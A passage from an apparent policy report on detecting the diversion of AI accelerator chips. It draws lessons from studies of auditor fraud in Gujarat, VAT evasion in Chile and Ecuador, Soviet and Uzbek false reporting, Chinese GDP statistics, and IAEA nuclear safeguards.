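Auditors seem to have picked pollution readings low enough to pass but not so low that they would attract attention. They even reported such readings for some plants that were much cleaner, perhaps because inventing a reading was cheaper than taking one.

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as within the limit. The reform reduced this share by about 80 percent, to roughly 5 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported higher pollution at plants under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from choosing more honest auditors.

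About six months after the last audits, the reformed plants also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Nearly all of this reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which were the most likely to be punished if auditors reported accurately. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities over 70 percent of the time when a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but less than 10 percent of the time when the excess was less than half the limit. The share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Similarly, accurate records might not deter a packager from diverting a few thousand accelerators if nobody punishes small discrepancies.

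The experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from making auditors independent of the plants, because the reformed plants received all the changes at once. Duflo and colleagues say that their sample was too small to test each change separately. They also argue that the changes depend on one another, since an auditor on a fixed fee could still take a bribe if there were no back-checks, and would still benefit from a reputation for leniency if plants chose whom to hire. Weaker, non-experimental evidence suggests that paying for accuracy had an effect of its own. When the accuracy bonus began, reported pollution at the reformed plants jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the trend and to the other plants.

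A chip inspector could use all of these measures at a packaging plant. Auditors assigned at random and paid from an industry levy could count the failed packages, which are otherwise documented only in the plant's own records. A second team could recount a random fifth of the batches. If an auditor falsified one count a month for a year, the second team would have a 93 percent chance of recounting at least one of them (1 − 0.8¹²). Recounts of scrap could also be more exact than repeat measurements of pollution, because emissions change from day to day but the contents of a sealed container do not.

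The clustering below the limit suggests another test. If inspectors accept losses of up to 5 percent, they should look more closely at a plant that reports 4.8 percent every quarter, although a mature production line may really be that steady.

The reform would be harder to copy in chip packaging because much more money is at stake. The difference between the highest and lowest fees in Gujarat was 17,500 rupees, or about $350. A packager that stood to gain $100 million, as in the earlier bribery example, could easily offer an auditor more than that. There are also far fewer advanced packaging plants than textile plants, so the same auditors and back-checkers would keep meeting the same managers. Duflo and colleagues warn that even in Gujarat, the back-checkers might eventually start colluding with the auditors.

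### Why buyers ask for receipts

Trading partners can also provide a check on a firm's figures, and value-added tax (VAT) gives them a reason to do so. A firm pays VAT on its sales minus its purchases. In Chile the rate is 19 percent, so a supplier that declares a $100 sale to another firm owes $19 on it. The buyer can subtract $19 from its own tax bill, but only if it has a receipt. Pomeranz (2015) explains in *No Taxation without Information* that the supplier wants to understate the sale, while the buyer wants to overstate the purchase.

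If they agree to leave the sale out of both sets of books, the supplier's saving is the buyer's loss. This changes when the buyer is a consumer:

| Buyer of $100 of goods | Seller's tax if both omit the sale | Buyer's tax if both omit the sale | Joint saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another firm | $19 lower | $19 higher | $0 |
| A consumer | $19 lower | Unchanged | $19 |

Consumers have no VAT bill to reduce, so they have no reason to insist on a receipt. This means a shop can hide the sale without anyone's help. Evasion can then spread up the supply chain. A shop that has hidden most of its sales may have no tax left to reduce, so it can agree to buy goods without a receipt in return for a lower price. This lets the wholesaler hide that sale too.

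Pomeranz tested whether receipts deter firms from evading tax. Most Chilean firms kept handwritten books that the tax authority saw only during audits, so the authority could not simply compare their records. Instead, it sent letters to about 102,000 randomly chosen firms, most of them in December 2008. The letters said that the authority had selected the firm for analysis and might audit it if it found irregularities. About 306,600 other firms received no letter. If receipts already deterred evasion on sales between firms, the letters should mainly have increased declared sales to consumers.

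The warning initially raised the median VAT payment by about 12 percent, and the effect faded over about 15 months. Letters that appealed to civic duty or advertised the authority's website had no comparable effect. Among firms that sold to both businesses and consumers, the warning made them 1.33 percentage points more likely to declare higher consumer sales than a year earlier. The increases for sales to other firms (0.12 points) and for purchases (0.16 points) were not statistically significant.

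This evidence is indirect and holds only if firms did not read the letter as a warning about consumer sales in particular. Interviews before the mailing gave no sign that they would.

Smaller firms responded more strongly to the letters, which fits the argument by Kleven and colleagues that large firms evade less because they have more potential informers. However, small firms also sell more to consumers, and Pomeranz very cautiously estimates that this could explain almost two-thirds of the difference. Large firms may therefore evade less partly because of receipts, and not only because of informers.

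A second experiment examined how the effect spreads between firms. The authority planned to audit 5,600 very small, mostly rural firms suspected of evasion and warned a random half of them in advance. Delays and an earthquake limited the audits to about 27 percent of these firms, but their books identified 2,829 trading partners. Suppliers of the warned firms became 4.3 percentage points more likely to declare more VAT than a year earlier, while the warned firms' customers showed no significant change. Firms expecting an audit apparently wanted their purchases recorded, which forced their suppliers to declare the sales.

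Before the warning, many of these firms had kept reporting sales below their costs despite the VAT system. Pomeranz thinks they were probably right to assume that nobody would check. Collecting records from three stages of the chip supply chain would likewise achieve little if the firms did not expect anyone to compare them.

### A diverter does not want a receipt

Firms in a chip supply chain may not have the opposed interests that make VAT receipts useful. A business that pays VAT wants a receipt for every purchase, but a packager that plans to hide 10,000 accelerators wants the 20,000 logic dies and 80,000 HBM stacks inside them kept out of everyone's records. The packager is more like a consumer than a business that pays VAT, because if it asks the memory maker to leave the stacks out of its records, the two can agree without either losing money.

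An inspector could restore some of the opposition by making receipts valuable. For example, a government could require proof that the suppliers had declared an accelerator's dies and memory before it could be sold. Packagers would then demand documents for every part in the accelerators they sold openly, and suppliers could not under-report those parts without angering their customers. But a packager would still not want documents for the accelerators it planned to hide, and a secret buyer would not ask for them.

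Chile's tax authority also guards against forged receipts by stamping and numbering receipts before firms use them. A firm has to explain any missing numbers during an audit. Having a verifier, instead of the foundry, issue the dies' identification numbers would be a similar safeguard. Neither system stops a seller from handing over goods with no receipt or number.

### Moving the false figure

A firm that can no longer lie about one figure may start lying about another. In 2011 and 2012, Ecuador's tax authority sent almost 8,000 notices to companies that had declared less revenue than it had calculated from customers' tax filings, card payments, customs data and bank records. *Dodging the Taxman* (Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal, 2017) examined how the companies responded.

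Most companies did not respond to the notices. Only 11 to 19 percent filed a corrected return, depending on the tax year. The authority could prosecute a company for ignoring a notice only if it had delivered the notice in person, but it had sent the notices by email to save money.

When a notice stated the outside figure, companies that raised their declared revenue added 93 cents per dollar of the mismatch. But they also raised their declared costs by 96 cents for every dollar of added revenue, so their taxable profits hardly changed. They tended to choose costs that were hard to verify, most often "Other Administrative Costs". If the companies that filed corrections had matched the outside revenue figures and changed nothing else, they would have owed about $23 million more in tax. The notices actually raised about $2 million.

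The study compared each company's returns before and after the notice, without randomising who received one. However, companies that received no notice very rarely corrected old returns, so the notices almost certainly caused the changes. Some of the new costs may have been genuine expenses that the companies had forgotten along with the revenue, but this is unlikely to explain most of them. Of the companies that received notices, 28 percent had originally declared no revenue, and over half of the mismatches exceeded $50,000.

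A packaging plant could do the same thing with scrap. When an inspector points out a mismatch, the plant could claim it forgot to report just enough failed packages to explain the difference.

Not telling the plant the size of the mismatch may help. In its first round of notices, Ecuador's tax authority told companies that outside records showed more revenue than they had reported, but not how much more. Only 6 percent of the companies that filed corrections matched the outside figure exactly, compared with 35 to 39 percent in later rounds. Those that raised their reported revenue did so by 36 cents per dollar of mismatch. This was bad for tax collection, but it left a discrepancy that the authority could investigate.

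A chip inspector could similarly ask a packager to explain its scrap and stock before revealing the foundry's figure. This might work less well than in Ecuador, where companies seem to have underestimated how much the authority knew. A packager knows how many dies it received, and it can guess that an honest foundry will report the same number.

Some Ecuadorian companies understated both revenue and costs. In 26 percent of all returns, declared costs were lower than the outside records showed. Many of these companies owed no tax and so had little reason to list every expense, but 5 percent of returns with tax to pay also understated costs. Carrillo and colleagues explain that the tax authority looked closely at the ratio of profit to revenue when choosing whom to audit. A company that left out both sales and costs could appear smaller while keeping that ratio normal. A diverter who removes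 accelerators, dies and memory stacks from the records in the right proportions uses a similar method.

### Invented trading partners

A firm can also buy receipts from a company that does no real business. *Ghosting the Tax Authority* (Carrillo, Donaldson and colleagues, 2023) studied these "ghost firms" in Ecuador. According to a VoxEU summary, the client deducts the cost of a purchase that never took place, while the ghost firm pays no tax on the supposed sale. A genuine seller's receipts are normally believable because the seller would have to pay that tax, but a ghost firm can disappear before anyone collects it.

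Ecuador's tax authority identified 811 ghost firms. In 2015, about 5 percent of the firms in the study were clients of these ghost firms, meaning they claimed purchases from at least one. False purchases made up 14 percent of the average client's purchases by value. Larger firms were more likely to be clients. False purchases also made up a larger share of their purchases, except among the very largest firms. This is hard to reconcile with the theory that large firms can't cheat because too many people could inform on them, unless false invoices, like illegal tax shelters, involve only a few people.

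The false receipts had several distinctive patterns. Exact multiples of $500 made up 6.5 percent of them, compared with 0.7 percent of the same clients' other purchases. Many were for just under $5,000, the amount above which firms must pay through the financial system. December had more than twice as many false receipts as an average month in the first half of the year.

The authority found the ghost firms without knowing about these patterns. It used audits, whistle-blowers and tax records, looking especially for companies that declared little or no income but appeared as suppliers in other firms' filings. It then tried to reach the suspected firms at their registered addresses and by email, and published a list of those it could not find. It dropped about 7 percent of the candidates during this process, including firms that proved they were real.

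In 2016 the authority began pursuing the clients, which could not disappear as easily. It told 1,589 companies to remove the false purchases from their corporate income tax returns, and about a quarter of the notices led to a correction within 90 days. For every dollar of false purchases in the notices, the companies that responded reduced the relevant declared costs by 98 cents on average. Some declared higher costs elsewhere, but total declared costs still fell by 72 cents. The corrections added $20.6 million in tax, far more than the earlier notices about revenue had. Carrillo and colleagues see this as an advantage of challenging costs instead of revenue, since the companies did not systematically declare less revenue to compensate.

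A chip diverter would probably need a false customer or scrap dealer more than a false supplier. A packager could invoice 10,000 accelerators to a shell company and send them elsewhere, or pay a scrap dealer to falsely certify their destruction. The packager's records would balance, and the shell company or scrap dealer would confirm them. An inspector should therefore check that the customer or scrap dealer exists and ask to see the accelerators or the scrap. If inspections cover only shipments of at least 500 accelerators, an unusual number of shipments of 490 would be worth investigating.

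### When the government is hiding the chips

In all of these studies, the government was trying to discover the truth, and none of them tested what happens when the government conceals it. Their methods could still work in a single-state chain if a firm or its employees were diverting chips against the government's wishes. The government could assign and pay the auditors, order surprise recounts and punish firms whose records did not match.

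If the government ordered the diversion, assigning auditors at random would not prevent a false count, because the government could make whichever of its citizens was chosen sign it. Paying the auditors from a central fund would not make them independent, because the government would control the fund, and it would also have authority over the back-checkers. To copy the Gujarat reform, a foreign organisation would have to choose and pay the auditors and carry out the back-checks, and the government would have to let that organisation's staff into the plants without notice.

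Opposing interests between firms would be equally fragile. In Chile they exist because the state taxes sellers, gives buyers a deduction and can audit both. A government hiding chips would have no reason to maintain such incentives.

Enforcement would also be difficult. Most of the Ecuadorian companies ignored the notices about their revenue, even though the notices came from their own government. A foreign inspector who finds a mismatch has less power over the firms involved, and would have to rely on other governments to pressure the state that controls them.

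## Historical studies of false reporting in state-run economies

The Soviet state owned almost every factory, as well as the factories' suppliers and customers. Historians can now read the files of the courts and party investigators who handled false reporting there. These files offer some evidence on whether companies in a supply chain under a single state would all keep to the same false figures, or whether some would expose the others.

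### Soviet managers and their customers

Planners gave each Soviet factory and farm a production quota. A factory director who fell short by even one percent lost a bonus, usually worth 20 to 50 percent of basic salary, so many directors reported goods that did not exist. *Forging Success* (Harrison, 2010) studied this fraud using summaries of 59 trials from a crackdown in 1946 and 1947, and 88 cases from 1943 to 1962 in which Communist Party investigators upheld a complaint. Where party investigators recorded the size of the fraud, it averaged 22 percent of the quota.

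Having the same owner did not give suppliers and customers the same interests. A customer needed its supplies to meet its own quota, so it had a reason to object to a false delivery, much as a Chilean firm has a reason to insist on a VAT receipt. Harrison argues that a lying supplier risked immediate exposure unless the customer agreed to cover for it. Many customers did agree. The table sorts the party cases by method, with a few cases counted more than once:

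| Method | How the manager met the quota | Who had to cooperate | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden reserves | Used undeclared equipment, workers or land | Insiders | 5 |
| Early reporting | Counted unfinished goods and completed them later | The customer | 21 |
| Simple fraud | Invented output or delivered substandard goods | Nobody, if the customer failed to notice or care | 15 |
| Sham sales | Sold goods that did not exist, or sold the same goods twice | The customer, often with local officials | 23 |

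Another 31 cases did not fit any of these categories.

Local officials helped because the results of farms and factories in their area counted towards their own careers. In 1943 a tank factory in Cheliabinsk reported that it had met its August quota, but it finished the work only in mid-September and ended that month 44 percent short. The regional party secretary knew this and told the director to make up the difference quietly. Of the 454 people accused in the party cases, 92 were officials of the local party, local government or a ministry.

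Of the kinds of false reporting, sham sales most closely resemble a conspiracy between stages of a chip supply chain. In November 1960, farms in the Ovruch district of Ukraine could not supply enough potatoes. The state purchasing office gave them receipts for 2,000 tons anyway and paid them 680,000 rubles, on the understanding that they would deliver in the spring. When spring came they had no potatoes, so they "bought back" the missing ones at the retail price, for 1.4 million rubles. The farms could then show that they had sold 2,000 tons, and the purchasing office could show that it had bought and resold them at the normal profit.

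Comparing the quantities would have revealed no discrepancy, but the farms had lost 720,000 rubles and the industrial towns of eastern Ukraine never got the potatoes. An inspector of AI chips could look for similar side effects. A memory maker that leaves HBM stacks out of its sales records has still paid for the silicon, electricity and wages used to make them, so its cost per declared stack will look too high unless it also falsifies its records of those costs.

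Sham sales also became harder to sustain as they spread. In the late 1950s the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev wanted meat deliveries to rise from 8 million tons a year to more than 20 million. The party chief of the Riazan region made extravagant promises, and other regions followed. The regions sold the same meat to the state several times as it passed from one to another. A single region could cover a shortfall by buying from its neighbours, but this stopped working once they all tried it. The scandal broke in January 1961, after the promised meat failed to reach the shops.

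In the cases Harrison describes in detail, the complaints often came from people who had no part in the deal. Workers at the tank factory grumbled when it won a prize for its performance. In 1960, residents of Cheliabinsk were furious after officials accepted 36 unfinished apartment blocks, some without roofs. But whistle-blowers could expect retaliation, and the party usually treated offenders leniently. In four out of five cases, the worst penalty was a transfer to another post.

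Harrison also finds fewer groups of three to five offenders than a standard statistical curve predicts. He infers that groups of this size were the best at escaping detection, because they had enough members to back up a false story but not so many that someone was likely to defect. If he is right, collusion would be harder for a chip inspector to detect, since a group this small could span three supply-chain stages with one or two people at each. But the inference assumes that true group sizes followed the curve, which nobody can check. The known sham sales involved more than 12 people on average.

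These files cover only detected frauds, so they cannot show how often collusion succeeded. Harrison believes the known cases were a tiny fraction of the total.

### The Uzbek cotton affair

Soviet planners demanded six million tons of raw cotton a year from Uzbekistan under the five-year plan that began in 1976. Cucciolla (2017), in *The Crisis of Soviet Power in Central Asia*, describes how meeting this target, whatever the consequences, became a matter of political survival for the republic's leaders. When the farms could not grow enough, officials covered the shortfall by reporting cotton that did not exist.

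The false figures covered the whole supply chain. According to the Los Angeles Times' *New Uzbek Anti-Corruption Arrests Told*, investigators accused officials of inflating figures for cotton planted, harvested and sold to the state, and collecting payment for cotton that nobody had grown. For these figures to agree, purchasing points and processing plants had to record cotton that never arrived.

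Senior officials ordered at least some of the falsification. *Up Against the “Mafia”* (Loshak, 1988), a Moscow News profile of the investigator Telman Gdlian, reports that the republic's party leader ordered the head of its government to add 240,000 tons to the reported harvest. By October 1984 the ministers of finance, justice and cotton had lost their posts, according to *The great Uzbek scandal rocks Russia*, a press report from that month (Papers Past).

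Estimates of the scale differ. *Legitimation through Self‑Victimization* (Cucciolla 2017) cites figures of 270,000 to 340,000 tons of non-existent cotton a year and a total loss to the state of almost four billion rubles between 1976 and 1983. Loshak puts the false cotton at nearly a million tons in a single year. These estimates are about 5 percent and 17 percent of the six-million-ton target. The gap may be smaller if the lower estimate refers to cleaned fibre, which weighs roughly a third as much as raw cotton.

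The number of people involved is also uncertain. Cucciolla gives an official figure of more than 20,000 but notes that another historian, Donald Carlisle, puts the number above 58,000. Neither figure is a count of people who falsified cotton records, because only part of the corruption investigators found involved cotton.

Cucciolla and Loshak trace the exposure of Uzbekistan's false cotton reports to a 1983 bribery case in Bukhara, after Yuri Andropov had come to power in Moscow and begun a campaign against corruption. In their account, the discovery did not begin with a mismatch between cotton records from different stages of the supply chain. *COTTON IN UZBEKISTAN*, a popular account on the website Facts and Details, instead credits spy satellites that photographed empty fields, but this version is less well supported.

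Moscow already had people in Uzbekistan who should have noticed. To ensure loyalty to Moscow, the second-ranking party official there was always a Slav, and the head of the KGB, the security service, was always a Russian. The 1984 press report describes these watchdogs as "asleep — or worse". Sharaf Rashidov, the republic's long-time party leader, had local KGB leaders removed from Uzbekistan after they exposed the bribe-takers in Bukhara. Loshak also reports that a deputy interior minister visiting from Moscow took 10,000 rubles to keep quiet about local failings. Ordinary people did not complain either. In one village, the investigators found that nobody had reported the collective farm for paying no wages for six months.

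Loshak's article is an admiring portrait of Gdlian, and its details should be read with some caution. From 1989, the Uzbek press published accusations that Gdlian and his deputy had extorted confessions, including by torture. A later article, *The “Cotton Affair” and Last Repressive Policy of the Center in Uzbekistan*, also accuses the Moscow investigators of acting illegally. Cucciolla argues that Uzbekistan's new leaders distorted the affair to present their country as a victim of Soviet rule, but he also describes a review that sought to clear almost 3,500 prisoners. The guilt of many individuals is therefore in doubt, but historians still accept that officials reported large amounts of cotton that did not exist.

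### China's provinces and the statistics bureau

Chinese provinces have also overstated their output to impress the central government, which judges local leaders partly on economic growth. Local statistical offices formally belong to the National Bureau of Statistics, but local governments fund them and decide whom to promote. *A Forensic Examination of China's National Accounts* (Chen, Chen et al., 2019) found that the provinces' GDP figures added up to about 5 percent more than the bureau's national figure from the mid-2000s onwards, and that the whole excess came from industry.

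In a province's accounts, GDP measured by production has to equal consumption plus investment plus net exports. Local officials exaggerate investment even more than production, then lower reported net exports until the two sides agree. In 2016 the provinces' combined investment was higher than the bureau's figure by about 13 percent of GDP, and their combined net exports were lower by about 8 percent of GDP. The bureau uses customs records instead of the provinces' net export figures.

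Chen and colleagues used VAT to test whether the bureau had corrected the provinces' figures enough. Local governments had little reason to inflate VAT revenue because they had to pass most of it on to the central government. Since 2005 the tax authorities have also used a computer network to compare the tax on sales and purchases at each stage of production. Between 2009 and 2016, VAT revenue from industry grew by about 5.3 percent a year, 3.4 percentage points slower than official industrial output.

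"A Forensic Examination of China's National Accounts" concluded that the National Bureau of Statistics' corrections to local governments' figures were roughly accurate until 2007 or 2008 but too small afterwards. It estimates that China's GDP, before adjusting for inflation, grew by about 9.7 percent a year from 2010 to 2016, compared with the official 11.5 percent.

The economist David Dollar, in a comment published with the paper, thinks this gap is too large. China changed its VAT exemptions for exports around the 2008 financial crisis, which could have reduced tax revenue without any fall in output. A second estimate in the paper, based on electricity use, rail freight and trade, put growth only 0.6 percentage points below the official rate. Dollar thinks the evidence supports an overstatement of about one point a year.

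Another commentator, Wei Xiong, questions whether the VAT figures are reliable. Liaoning, Tianjin and Inner Mongolia have admitted to overstating tax revenue as well as GDP, although their new leaders may have exaggerated the fraud to get larger subsidies. Other researchers disagree even more widely about China's growth. Using satellite measurements, Yingyao Hu and Jiaxiong Yao found roughly twice as much misreporting in a 2019 paper, whereas Hunter Clark and two co-authors argued in 2017 that official figures may understate growth.

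Despite these disagreements, the Chinese case shows that departments of one state can keep records that contradict each other. The tax authorities wanted revenue and local leaders wanted promotion, and nobody made their figures agree. An inspector examining a chip supply chain within a single state might find useful evidence in tax, customs or electricity records that officials created for other purposes.

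The inspector would need access to those records, however, and a government can deny it. The statistics bureau restricted researchers' access to its data on individual firms after 2007. In the discussion of the paper, the economist Eswar Prasad recalled a former senior Chinese official who had compiled his own GDP figures and presented them to the government. Two weeks later, the bureau told him in a letter that no other institution could legally collect GDP data.

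### Deceiving the government or obeying it

In most of these cases, people lied to a central government that wanted accurate figures. The Soviet, Uzbek and Chinese evidence therefore applies only by analogy to a government that itself hides chips from foreigners. Nuclear inspectors have dealt directly with governments that hid things from them.

Such a government can keep accurate accounts for its own use and give the inspector a false set. The tax office, the planners and the chip companies may still check one another, but the government, not the inspector, will hear about their disagreements and any complaints from workers.

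Soviet managers and Chinese provinces also mostly claimed more than they had produced, whereas a chip diverter claims less. Overstating output creates a shortage of goods such as potatoes or apartments, which somebody may eventually notice, but the surplus hidden by understating it goes to a buyer who has good reason to keep quiet.

Harrison's cases of hidden reserves are the closest match to this. One cotton farm in Uzbekistan, for example, concealed some of its land so that its yields would look higher. In all five cases, investigators learned of the hidden reserves only because an insider also reported the manager for other abuses, such as corruption or nepotism. Harrison suggests there were so few cases because hiding reserves usually worked.

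The cotton affair is the closest case to concealment on a government's orders, if Uzbekistan is treated as the suspect state and Moscow as the foreign inspector. The republic's leaders had authority over the farms, purchasing offices and ministries, and they kept up the deception for about eight years. At the 10 percent quarterly risk of exposure in the earlier example, a scheme would have had only a 3 percent chance of lasting that long. The affair is famous partly because it lasted so long, so it does not show how long such schemes typically last.

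The false reporting also lasted because Moscow tolerated corruption in the republic until Andropov's campaign, so a determined inspector might have uncovered it sooner. But once Moscow decided to act, it could send more than a hundred investigators, arrest ministers and confiscate their property, and a foreign chip inspector would have none of these powers.

The Uzbek leaders also relied on bribes to secure cooperation and silence, and a bribery case led investigators to them. A government that can compel both does not need bribes and would not leave that evidence.

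## Nuclear inspections: checking facilities that answer to one state

Since 1962 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has inspected nuclear plants whose own governments may be hiding something. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let the IAEA check that their uranium and plutonium stay in peaceful use. The IAEA calls these checks safeguards. A government that wanted to break its promise could give orders to its reactors, fuel factories and storage sites all at once, so it would have the same power over nuclear records that the government of a single-state chip supply chain has over counts of dies, memory stacks and accelerators.

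Each state, rather than the IAEA, records how much nuclear material its plants receive, process and ship, and reports the totals to the agency. Inspectors compare these reports with the plants' records and with their own measurements. The IAEA's glossary of safeguards terms (2022) lists three things that this work should detect in most treaty members: diversion of declared material from declared facilities, undeclared production at those facilities, and undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country.

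### When the suspect owns the plant

Governments also protect nuclear material from thieves, and the IAEA has often borrowed the equipment they use. Johnston and Maerli (2003), in *International vs. Domestic Nuclear Safeguards*, argue that this can be a mistake because the two tasks have opposite suspects:

| | A state guarding its own material | International inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| Suspect | A thief, terrorist or disloyal employee | The state |
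| Owner of the plant and the material | The state, which is doing the guarding | The state, which is the suspect |
| Plant staff | Help the guards | May help to hide violations |
| Suspect's resources | Usually modest | Those of a whole country |
| A person who cheats | Betrays the country | Often obeys the country's orders |
| Risk to a person who is caught | Prison, injury or death | Usually little |

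One source estimates that a state can call on a million to a billion times more people and money than an individual or small group. The same source criticises a suggestion that the security fences around Russian nuclear sites could help foreign inspectors monitor a treaty, because the fences belong to the country under inspection. A chipmaker's locked storerooms, serial-number lists and compliance staff have the same limitation if its own government is diverting the chips.

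The inspectors' equipment spends most of its time in the possession of the state being inspected. IAEA cameras are mounted on walls the state owns, and plant staff sometimes attach the seals while inspectors watch. Johnston and Maerli doubted that the seals in use in 2003 were secure enough for this. Seals are meant to reveal tampering, not prevent it. *Deterring Nuclear Proliferation*, a safeguards textbook by Rosenthal, Fishbone and colleagues (2019), explains that inspectors sometimes remeasure material even when its seal looks intact. The state also has to accept each inspector before they can work there, and it receives between a day and a week of notice for most routine inspections.

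### Three gaps in the accounts

Suppose a plant begins the year with 100 kg of plutonium. Its supplier reports sending another 52 kg, but the plant measures only 50 kg on arrival. The plant then ships 60 kg to a customer, so its stock at the end of the year should be

100 + 50 − 60 = 90 kg

The plant declares 88 kg, but an inspector's measurements indicate that it has only 84 kg. The IAEA has a name for each of the three gaps in these figures:

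| Gap | Figures compared | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Shipper/receiver difference | Supplier reports 52 kg, plant measures 50 kg | 2 kg |
| Material unaccounted for | Plant's books imply 90 kg, plant declares 88 kg | 2 kg |
| Operator–inspector difference | Plant declares 88 kg, inspector measures 84 kg | 4 kg |

All three gaps can have innocent causes. Scales are imprecise, and a thin layer of plutonium may coat the insides of pipes and tanks. But a state could also hide a diversion in any of them. It could take 2 kg during delivery and blame the scales. It could take 2 kg from the plant, declare truthfully what remained and attribute the loss to measurement error. Or it could take 4 kg and claim it was still there. The three gaps total 8 kg, the amount of plutonium that the IAEA thinks might be enough to make a bomb.

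A government that controls both the supplier and the plant can remove two of these gaps without moving any plutonium, by ordering the supplier to report 50 kg and the plant to declare a stock of 90 kg. All the declarations then agree, as they do when three colluding chip companies subtract a diversion from their counts in proportion. But the inspector still measures 84 kg, so the operator–inspector difference grows from 4 kg to 6 kg. The other 2 kg are now missing from the supplier's accounts, and an inspector could find that gap by measuring the supplier's stock.

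The operator–inspector difference therefore remains useful when one government controls every record, because inspectors supply one of its two figures. But it is only as reliable as their measurement. Plutonium in waste is hard to measure, so the state can exaggerate how much went there. The expected error is about 1 percent for the accounts of a plant that separates plutonium, but 25 percent for a waste store. Exaggerating waste is like a packaging plant reporting failed packages that never existed, and the IAEA responds by verifying the waste too.

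At large plants, even careful measurement can miss the loss of enough plutonium for a bomb. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995), a report for the US Congress, conventional accounting could not reliably detect the loss of a bomb's worth of plutonium a year from a plant that processed much more than 100 tons of used reactor fuel. Such fuel is about 1 percent plutonium, so 100 tons contain roughly 1,000 kg of it. A measurement error of 1 percent is then 10 kg, more than the 8 kg inspectors are looking for.

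Inspectors cannot measure everything, so they choose items at random. Rosenthal and colleagues give the example of a store with 40 cans, each holding about 2 kg of plutonium. The state empties four cans and leaves them on the shelf, so an inspector who only counts the cans finds nothing wrong. An inspector who tests 18 cans at random has about a 90 percent chance of picking at least one of the empty ones.

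The right test depends on how the state has disguised the theft of nuclear material. Lifting a can would reveal that it is empty. If the state has refilled it with something equally heavy, a neutron detector would expose the substitute. If the state has taken just 0.1 kg from each can, every can still emits neutrons, so the inspector needs a precise measurement or a laboratory sample. The IAEA therefore uses quick tests on many items and accurate ones on a few.

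The same sampling formula works for chips. To have a 90 percent chance of finding at least one of 50 dummies in a warehouse of 1,000 accelerators, an inspector would have to test 46. The test would have to show that the accelerator works, since the replica servers in the Super Micro case reportedly carried genuine-looking labels.

### Material that moves between plants

Some ways of hiding a diversion require several plants to cooperate. The IAEA assumes that plants under one government will do so, and it has a response to each method:

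| Method of concealment | Response |
|---|---|
| Borrow material from another plant during an inspection, so that inspectors count it twice | Inspect both plants at the same time, or arrive at short notice |
| Claim that missing material is on its way to another plant | Match every shipment with a receipt |
| Have the sender and the receiver report the same false quantity | Measure the material independently |
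| Replace missing material with dummies | Test a random sample, and seal containers after checking them |

Matching shipments with receipts is the response most like reconciliation in a chip supply chain, and it has the same weakness when one government controls both plants. The IAEA also matches transfers between countries, and those matches are better evidence than matches within one country.

When the IAEA decides how much routine inspection a plant needs, it also considers "the international interdependence of nuclear activities" and how independent the plant's operator is from the national authority that keeps the accounts. Independence between record-keepers therefore affects how much inspectors have to do, but it does not replace their visits.

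Borrowing would be a realistic danger for chips, because a truck can move thousands of accelerators overnight. But unlike uranium powder, accelerators have electronic IDs, so an inspector who recorded the IDs in one warehouse would recognise the same chips in the next, provided the IDs were genuine and unique.

Simultaneous inspections need many inspectors, and the IAEA cannot afford to keep people at every large plant to watch material move. At some uranium plants it uses "mailbox declarations" instead. The operator enters the weight and other details of each container into an IAEA computer and cannot change them afterwards. The container must then stay at the plant for an agreed time. Inspectors arrive on random dates and measure the containers there. The operator therefore has to commit to a figure before learning whether anyone will check it. Ecuador's tax authority gained a similar advantage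 by withholding its own revenue figures from companies.

Random visits work less well if the state knows about them in advance. Rosenthal and colleagues note that border officials know when an inspector enters the country, that airlines send passenger lists ahead, and that a plant can delay inspectors at the gate. The IAEA avoids some of these problems in Canada and Japan, where it stations inspectors permanently.

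In some places the IAEA now treats several plants, or even all of a country's plants, as one large facility with a single account, and no longer compares one plant with the next. Inspectors then need to verify only what is in stock and what crosses the boundary of this area, not transfers inside it. Canada tested the idea in the early 1980s. In Japan, inspectors divided three neighbouring plutonium plants into seven zones by the form of the material, ignoring the boundaries between the plants, and put instruments or cameras where material passes from one zone to the next.

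This suggests that inspectors could check a single-state chip supply chain by concentrating on what enters and leaves the chain as a whole. If the government can make the foundry, the memory maker and the packager agree on any figure, inspectors lose little by ignoring those companies' records of deliveries to one another. Taking stock is difficult, however, because all the material inside the chain has to be available for checking within one short period, or the state can move it around. This was easier at Canada's plants because their work paused at the end of each year, but chip factories run continuously.

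### Iraq: correct accounts beside a secret programme

Iraq was a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited its nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha. They had access only to the locations Iraq had declared. Iraq was using other buildings on the same site, and places elsewhere in the country that the IAEA knew nothing about, to try to enrich uranium for a bomb. Hans Blix, then head of the IAEA, later described its secret enrichment programmes as "in the billion-dollar range".

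The inspectors' checks on declared material had not revealed this. The programme became fully known only after Iraq lost the Gulf War of 1991, when the United Nations Security Council gave the IAEA the power to go almost anywhere in the country. Inspectors still routinely relied on other governments for information about where to look. They found documents describing the weapons work, and they took environmental samples by wiping surfaces with clean cloths to pick up tiny particles of uranium or plutonium.

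Iraq's secret programme was the nuclear equivalent of an undeclared chip factory. More precise accounting at declared facilities would probably not have exposed it. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that finding undeclared facilities was probably more important than small improvements in accounting at declared ones. It also warned against neglecting declared facilities, because states would start diverting material from them if that became easy.

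According to Rosenthal and colleagues, nobody has detected or reported a meaningful diversion of declared material from plants under the treaty's safeguards. Countries that wanted weapons have generally built secret facilities with no connection to declared ones. This may mean the checks deter diversion, although undetected diversions would also be missing from the record.

A secret packaging plant might be less attractive to a chip diverter because any dies and HBM taken from declared plants would be missing from those plants' accounts. But inspectors would notice the gap only if they had a reliable count of the dies and HBM at the declared plants.

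### North Korea: samples against a declaration

North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 but did not accept inspections until 1992. During those years it ran a reactor and reprocessed some of the used fuel to extract plutonium. When inspections began, it had to declare all its nuclear material. It reported reprocessing only a limited number of fuel rods.

North Korea's government controlled the reactor, the reprocessing plant, the waste stores and all their records, so it could have prepared a history in which every figure agreed. But the IAEA analyzed samples of the plutonium and of particles at the site, and the results indicated more reprocessing than North Korea had declared.

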